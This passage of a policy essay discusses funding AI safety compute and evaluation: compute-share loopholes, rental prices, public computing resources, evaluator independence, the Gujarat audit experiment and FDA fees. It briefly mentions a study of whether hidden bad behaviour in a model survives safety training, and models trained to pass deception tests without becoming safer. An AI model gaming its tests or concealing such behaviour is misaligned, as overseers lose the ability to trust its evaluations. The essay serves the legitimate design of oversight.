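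Old chips can inflate the count if the law measures chip-hours without adjusting for speed. Suppose a developer has 80,000 new chips and 20,000 old ones that are a third as fast. If it gives its safety teams 5,000 old chips, they have 5% of the chips but only 1.9% of the capacity. The concern is realistic, since OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly worked on the company's oldest hardware. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit and publish the conversion ratios. Conversion corrects for speed, but an old chip may also have too little memory, or too slow a connection to other chips, for experiments on the newest models. A regulator could require that safety teams get roughly the same mix of hardware as capability teams.

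Developers can also reduce the total that safety compute is measured against by moving capability research elsewhere. If a developer uses 80 of 1,000 units of research compute for safety, it misses a 10% minimum. If it moves 200 units of capability research to an affiliate, it has 80 out of 800 and complies. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer can cover several legal entities, which would bring the affiliate's compute back into the total. The definition is harder to apply to an independent contractor that sells data or experiments to several developers. An auditor could look for large payments to such companies, or for models and datasets that came from outside and match no job in the developer's log.

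### When safety work speeds up capability research

Spillover makes a minimum share harder to set as well as to enforce. Not knowing whether safety work advances capability can add up to 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk in the main version of Gan's model, and that maximum rises to between 7.2 and 10.7 points in other versions. The other unknowns that Gan tested, including whether safety knowledge fades over time and whether it loses value as models become stronger, add at most about 1 point.

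A regulator might set a higher safety share because it expects spillover to bring customers better models sooner. Without that spillover, customers would lose more than the regulator had allowed for. Spillover, if it did occur, would also speed up progress and leave less time to build up safety knowledge before each dangerous level of capability arrived.

The exact sizes depend on Gan's assumptions, including a starting risk of 75%, but they suggest a useful check auditors could make before any law sets a rate. Dean and Larsen's logs would include the code and data behind each research job, so an auditor could sample last year's safety projects and count how many of their methods the developer later used to train a more capable model. If few were used this way, regulators could treat most safety research as a separate activity, but if many were, the strict rule for mixed work would deny credit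 to much of safety teams' work.

### Measuring results instead

Regulators could avoid many of these disputes by judging how safe a developer's models are, regardless of how much compute went into them. Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some research depends more on human expertise. If its safety researchers found a way to run an experiment with one chip-hour instead of 100, their share of the company's compute would fall unless they ran more experiments.

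A rule based on results would also reward changes that a required compute share doesn't count. The AI Futures Project gives the example of algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. Under a ceiling on estimated risk, companies would have a reason to adopt them together, because every company's risk would fall. They could also advance faster whenever they had strong evidence that doing so was safe. The group thinks a well-implemented version of this rule would be ideal.

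But results are harder to measure than chip-hours. If a model passes every test for deception, it may be honest, or the tests may be too easy. Developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in other situations. Some safety research takes years to produce anything useful, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that it prevents. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree widely about the same developer's risk. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk assessment is subjective and considers a risk ceiling more vulnerable than compute shares to an incompetent or malicious government.

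Testing for a particular dangerous ability gives a clearer result than measuring a compute share, so regulators could require a developer to pass such tests before release and use a compute share only for longer-term research. Regulators would still need compute logs because, as Dean and Larsen point out, a developer can follow a safety rule on some of its compute and hide the rest. It could show the auditor a model that passes every test while training a riskier one on unlogged chips.

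## Buying compute on the market or through a pooled fund

A safety institute, university or auditor with money can buy compute itself. Its invoices show how many chip-hours it used and what they cost, so nobody has to reconstruct those figures from a developer's records. But it has to find a supplier with available chips, and whoever funds the purchase may gain influence over its conclusions.

### Ways to buy

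SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by length of contract. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps buyers find chips, so it has a close view of the market and an interest in it. The most flexible option is on-demand rental, in which a buyer pays a posted hourly price and can start and stop at any time. Providers rarely change that price, so in a shortage the chips tend to run out before the price catches up with demand.

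A provider may also offer interruptible chips, which it can take back at short notice. These suit a training run that saves its progress every hour, but are much less suitable for a long test of AI agents, because an interruption can spoil the result.

With reserved capacity, a buyer commits to a number of chips for months or years and pays for them even when they are idle. Suppose a chip costs $3.50 an hour on demand and $2.80 on a one-year contract, which are invented but realistic prices. The contract is cheaper only if the buyer uses the chip for more than 80% of the year, or 292 days. A university with one five-week experiment should rent on demand if it can. Ten universities with such experiments could share a reserved cluster and save about 17% if they were willing to take turns.

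Frontier developers dominate contracts of four to five years, which often cover tens of thousands of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, they have also been taking shorter contracts and renewing leases on older chips, so they compete with much smaller buyers.

Public bodies usually have to hold a competitive tender for large purchases. The buyer publishes its requirements, such as the type and number of chips, the speed of the connections between them, the security rules and the dates. Suppliers bid, and the buyer scores the bids on price and quality. This protects public money but takes months, and prices can change in that time. The one-year contract price of an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A university that fixed its budget in October and signed in March would have got 28% fewer hours. A buyer can shorten the process by approving several suppliers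 in advance and asking only those for quotes.

Researchers who cannot buy compute from their own budgets can apply for a cash grant, which can also pay for staff and data, or a voucher that covers only compute. Unlike a company's credits, a voucher can be valid with any approved supplier. If a voucher is for a number of chip-hours instead of a sum of money, the funder bears the risk that prices will rise.

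### What an hour costs

The reported price of a chip-hour depends on how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two hourly prices for the H100. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds, which are specialist providers of AI chips, stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. The two measures use different data, so the gap isn't simply the discount a good negotiator would get, but a small buyer should probably budget for the higher figure.

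Newer chips cost more and their prices are less certain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported prices for 28 November from an index it did not name. A few days earlier, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quoted a much lower B300 price from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for compute.

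| Nvidia chip | Price per hour | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | $2.74 | Completed rentals, mid-October |
| H100 | $3.53 | Advertised median, mid-October (provisional) |
| H100 | $2.95 | Implied price, 28 November |
| H200 | $6.88 | Implied price, 28 November |
| B200 | $9.52 | Implied price, 28 November |
| B300 | $10.85 | Implied price, 28 November |
| B300 | $7.19 | Liquid Compute index, late November |

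One B300 price is about 50% higher than the other, so a buyer needs real quotes to set a budget. The buyer also may not need the newest chip. SemiAnalysis finds that the latest systems are best for running very large models, while H100s can still give the best value for training.

Most GPU rental prices rose sharply during 2026. From January to October, prices rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A cash grant budgeted at January prices and spent on H200s in October would have bought only 38% of the planned hours.

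People who buy model queries may instead have seen prices fall. In November, Nvidia told investors that AI token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, as IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports. Nvidia also said that renters were renewing multi-year leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. An evaluation that only needs a model's answers may therefore have become cheaper while research on the same model's activations became more expensive. Nvidia's average will not match every evaluator's bill, since the newest models cost more than most.

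Better price information could help buyers plan. CME, the American futures exchange, announced that it would list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices from 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). A safety fund that expected to rent H100s in six months could in principle buy futures now and use any gain to cover a higher rent. This would protect its budget, but the fund would still have to find chips to rent.

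S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US rental prices for four Nvidia chips, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible use. A regulator could value donated chip-hours using independent prices like these instead of the donor's list price.

### One study's budget

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a hidden bad behavior in an open-weight model survives safety training. It plans to fine-tune several versions of the model on 64 H100s for 30 days, plus six days for runs that fail or need repeating, for a total of 55,296 chip-hours. The team will then run a related test 1,000 times on a closed model at $50 a run, the lowest metered price in *FutureSim*. Two researchers will work on the study for four months, at an assumed cost of $15,000 a month each.

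| Item | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55,296 H100-hours | $152,000 | $195,000 |
| 1,000 runs on a closed model | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Staff | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $322,000 | $365,000 |

Compute of both kinds makes up around two thirds of the total. This is far more than in the $24 bias study, but a large research grant could still cover it. Storage and data transfer would add some cost.

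Finding the 64 chips could be harder than paying for them. When SemiAnalysis looked for a cluster of this size in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. On-demand capacity was gone for every type of chip, and customers who had some were keeping it. Nvidia said in November that its cloud partners' chips were fully in use.

After the United States tightened its export rules, data centres in Asia that had expected Chinese customers were looking for American ones, the chief executive of Liquid Compute told Bloomberg, whose story The Business Times carried. Their capacity helps a team studying an open model, but it may not help an auditor whose contract forbids sending confidential material abroad.

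Brundage and colleagues list practical problems with paid queries, including very low rate limits and software faults that appear only after hours of testing. Some providers switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the customer. An evaluator can then spend the whole $50,000 budgeted for the closed model on results for a version it did not mean to test. Its contract should therefore require the provider to keep the model version fixed, give notice of changes and refund runs that the provider's faults have ruined.

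### Public machines

Universities can also apply for time on computers that governments run or pay for. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation in January 2024. Researchers submit proposals for review, and successful applicants get time on federal supercomputers or on resources that companies have donated. A government task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, but NAIRR was still a pilot in mid-2026. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its early themes, but no fixed share of its resources is set aside for safety research.

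California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, creates a consortium to design a public computing cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027. Those provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. Safe AI is among CalCompute's aims, but the law doesn't specify how much computing safety researchers would get.

The United Kingdom operates larger machines. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100, and a smaller system in Cambridge called Dawn. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times as powerful, and it aims to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. AISI has priority access, while other safety researchers apply alongside everyone else.

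Isambard-AI's chip count is less than 0.5% of the number of H100-equivalents Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but it could still run the university's study more than 800 times a year. Even a small reserved share of a machine like this would support a lot of safety research. The submission to Britain's *Future of compute review* argued that more academic compute would also improve scrutiny of commercial research and shift incentives towards society's longer-term interests.

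Allocating compute by application works badly for audits. An evaluator with 20 business days cannot wait for a decision from a panel that meets every three months. A public facility could instead reserve some capacity for approved evaluators and let other users run interruptible jobs on it until an evaluator needs it.

Heim and Anderljung proposed that NAIRR scrutinise applicants more closely the more compute they request, since large experiments can produce dangerous models. This review would also apply, probably rightly, to a safety team that wants to train a deliberately deceptive model to study how to detect such models.

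Heim and Anderljung also wanted NAIRR to host models on a platform that supports fine-tuning and interpretability research. Academics could then study each other's models without publishing the weights.

Government money and company donations can also go into one programme. AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control, began in July 2025 with £15 million from public, philanthropic and corporate backers. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in credits. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Researchers apply to the programme instead of to each company, so no single donor can choose the projects. However, the credits tie some projects to one provider.

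### Cash or compute

A compulsory scheme could collect money for recipients to spend on compute, or make developers hand over compute directly. Collecting money usually costs the economy less because recipients can rent from whoever loses least by giving up the chips. At Anthropic's average of $6.84 in revenue per dollar spent serving customers, a chip-hour that costs $2.95 brings in about $20. A developer short of chips could lose up to $20 million in revenue if it had to give evaluators a million chip-hours, but the evaluators might have rented similar hours elsewhere for about $3 million.

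The law could avoid much of this waste by letting the developer rent chips from someone else for the evaluator to use. The evaluator would get the same hours, while the developer would have to find the capacity and bear the risk of a price rise. This makes sense in a shortage because a developer with long-standing suppliers is more likely than a university to find capacity.

A direct transfer of compute has an advantage when none is available to rent. At $2.95 an hour, a safety fund with $100 million could pay for about 3,900 H100s all year, but in early 2026 it might have struggled to find that many at any price. A law requiring a developer to deliver a set number of GPU-hours by a set date would have put evaluators ahead of the developer's own projects.

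Unless the law is very specific, developers will prefer to give the compute they need least. A team that needs 64 chips in March can't use a million chip-hours in the last week of December, and it may not be able to use old or interruptible chips either. The recipient should be able to choose the dates within reason and to refuse hours that do not meet the specification. Each of these choices makes the transfer more expensive for the developer and more like a cash payment.

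The burden of a direct transfer is also harder to see than that of a government grant. Taxpayers can find the grant in a budget, but they cannot see the revenue that a developer lost or the research it postponed. This may help a law requiring transfers to pass, but it makes the law harder to judge later.

| | Cash to buy compute | Compulsory in-kind transfer | Voluntary credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
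| Cost | Appears on an invoice | Falls on the developer, mostly out of sight | The donor sets the stated value |
| Price rises | Recipient gets fewer hours | Developer pays more | Credits buy less if the donor raises its prices |
| Supply in a shortage | There may be nothing to rent | Secure if the law fixes amounts and dates | The donor may give less |
| Choice of hardware | Recipient chooses | Depends on the specification | Usually limited to the donor's products |
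| Closed models | Whatever the developer will sell | Only if the law includes model use | Usually ordinary queries |
| Pressure on the recipient | Comes from whoever awards the money | Developer can be slow or unhelpful | Donor can decline to renew |

Cash is normally the better choice for research on open models. A funder could prepare for shortages by reserving some capacity in advance, as frontier developers do. Auditing a closed model requires access that neither money nor rented chips can secure, so the law has to require developers to grant it. Once that requirement is in place, it makes sense to run many of the tests on the developer's own servers, which leaves the question of who pays for them.

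By Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's margin, queries with a list price of $50,000 would cost a similar developer about $7,500 to serve. If a fund paid list price with money from a levy on developers, most of that money would go back to the company under test as profit. The fund could instead negotiate to pay only the cost of serving the queries, or the law could require developers to provide them free.

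### Who pays AI evaluators now

Brundage and colleagues report that most AI assessment organisations are supported by philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. Governments also pay for their own testers. AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR, a non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, has between 21 and 50 people. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and credits.

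When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even an honest auditor might give the client the benefit of the doubt in a few close cases, or leave out a test that would delay the release.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still feel pressure from it, because the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model. This makes independence harder to secure in AI than in most industries. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund removes the financial pressure but leaves the developer in control of access.

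Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, by a regulator-run pool, by business customers in high-stakes fields, or through an industry-wide levy. They see particular promise in insurers and regulators, though an insurer has little reason to care about harms outside its policy or beyond what it could pay. They recommend none of these models yet, because there is little evidence on how well the models work.

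### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain polluting plants there had to submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

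The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change several things at once:

- The auditors came by random assignment, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the readings.
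- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a common form of air pollution, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than skill.

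The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The largest polluters made most of the cuts. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act on an honest report. In 2015 the Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment more widely.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the checks or the new way of paying. A government that copied only the central pool could not expect the full effect.

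### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers now choose most of their outside evaluators, and an evaluator that wants repeat business has the same reason to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors had. Suppose three firms are qualified to test a model for a certain danger and one is lenient. A developer that can choose will pick the lenient firm every time. With random assignment, it would get that firm a third of the time, and its chance of getting it for four audits in a row would be about 1%.

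There may not be three firms, however. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety tests of frontier AI. The organisations also specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks, while Apollo Research mostly tests for deception. A random draw across all organisations might assign a biologist to test for deception, and a draw within one specialty might have only one candidate. Gujarat, by contrast, had an established group of auditors doing fairly standard work.

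Repeating an auditor's measurements is also harder in AI. An engineer in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team of AI evaluators would need the same model version, settings and level of access. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators often don't publish these details, and that organisations use different standards for what counts as a dangerous result.

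Rare behaviour makes the comparison even harder. Suppose an auditor claims that a model never misbehaved in 3,000 runs, and a second team repeats 300 of them at $50 each, for $15,000. The second team has a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour that occurs once in every 100 runs, but only a 26% chance if it occurs once in every 1,000. Checking the original logs would be a cheaper way to find out whether the auditor had never done the runs or had left some out.

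Repeating a test and getting the same result shows only that the auditor reported it honestly, not that the test was hard enough. An auditor can measure a plant's emissions at the chimney, but an evaluator has to invent ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and a lazy evaluator can report truthfully on easy tests. An AI scheme would need experts to judge the choice of tests as well as the results.

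In Gujarat, the regulator could require plants to admit the auditors it sent. Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would have no effect if a developer could turn its evaluator away or offer only two days of ordinary queries. The law would have to give an assigned evaluator the same access as one the developer would have chosen.

### Drug companies' fees

The United States has paid for much of its drug review with industry fees since 1992. A company that wants to sell a new medicine applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own staff decide whether the medicine is safe and effective. In the 2026 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost $4,682,003. Companies also paid an annual fee of $442,213 for each approved product, up to a limit. A small company can get its first application fee waived. Industry fees pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human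 drugs.

The company pays the FDA but cannot choose who reviews its drug. It owes the same fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The law also requires Congress to maintain its own contribution, so that fees add to public money instead of replacing it. An AI safety fund could adopt all three rules. One drug application fee would pay for about a dozen studies like the university's.

Critics worry that the industry has gained influence over the whole process. Congress renews the programme every five years, after the FDA has negotiated with the companies. In return for the fees, the FDA commits to review targets. For most new drugs, it aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months of accepting the application.

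Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before their review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA officials reanalyzed the data and disputed the result. Supporters of the fees reply that delaying useful drugs also harms patients, and that the money let the FDA hire reviewers and clear a backlog.

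The dispute is relevant to AI because developers care more about release dates than about fees. If they paid for a pool of evaluators, they would probably ask for guaranteed turnaround times, and a fund that depended on them might agree. It would be safer for the government to set the time allowed for a test separately from the fee. Fee income also depends on how many applications arrive. If a few developers provided all of a fund's income and two of them merged or delayed their models, the evaluators could lose staff who would be very hard to replace. The fund would need reserves or public money to cover years when its income fell.

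The American system for auditing public companies is a less demanding model. Public companies pay a support fee, based largely on their size, to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. The board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the fee funds checks on the auditor's work but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. This is closer to the repeat measurements in Gujarat than to the central pool.

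### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, these developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly.

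The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund. Evaluators would certify their independence and disclose who pays them. The government could license them, and people could have to wait before moving between evaluators and developers. A public agency could also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high.

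Anthropic firmly recommends requiring developers to engage an evaluator, but presents the fund and random assignment as options. A legislature could therefore adopt the main proposal and still let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An agency that bases its ratings only on the public reports may reward good writing, so it should also repeat some of the tests.

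The framework does not set a compute budget for the evaluator, but it lets a government agency act if the evaluator lacked the time or access for a sound evaluation. Remedies could include blocking further releases. If "access" included enough queries and parallel runs, which a legislature could specify, developers would have a strong reason to supply the compute.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the design. A common fund would spread the cost over its competitors, and the thresholds would exempt many smaller companies. The evaluators would also examine Anthropic itself. These interests do not make the ideas wrong, and random assignment would reduce Anthropic's control over its own audits.

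Sudden growth in demand could also lower the quality of audits. Brundage and colleagues say that if every frontier developer asked for the most demanding kind of audit at once, existing organisations could not do them all, though broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable. A fund that paid only for completed audits would encourage evaluators to hurry. It would do better to spend some of its money on training people and on the fixed costs of new organisations, including reserved compute, before paying per audit. Anthropic also recommends support for new evaluators, and suggests that a government agency could eventually do some or all of the work itself. The agency would then depend on the government of the day for its budget, and some independent evaluators would still be useful as a check on its staff.
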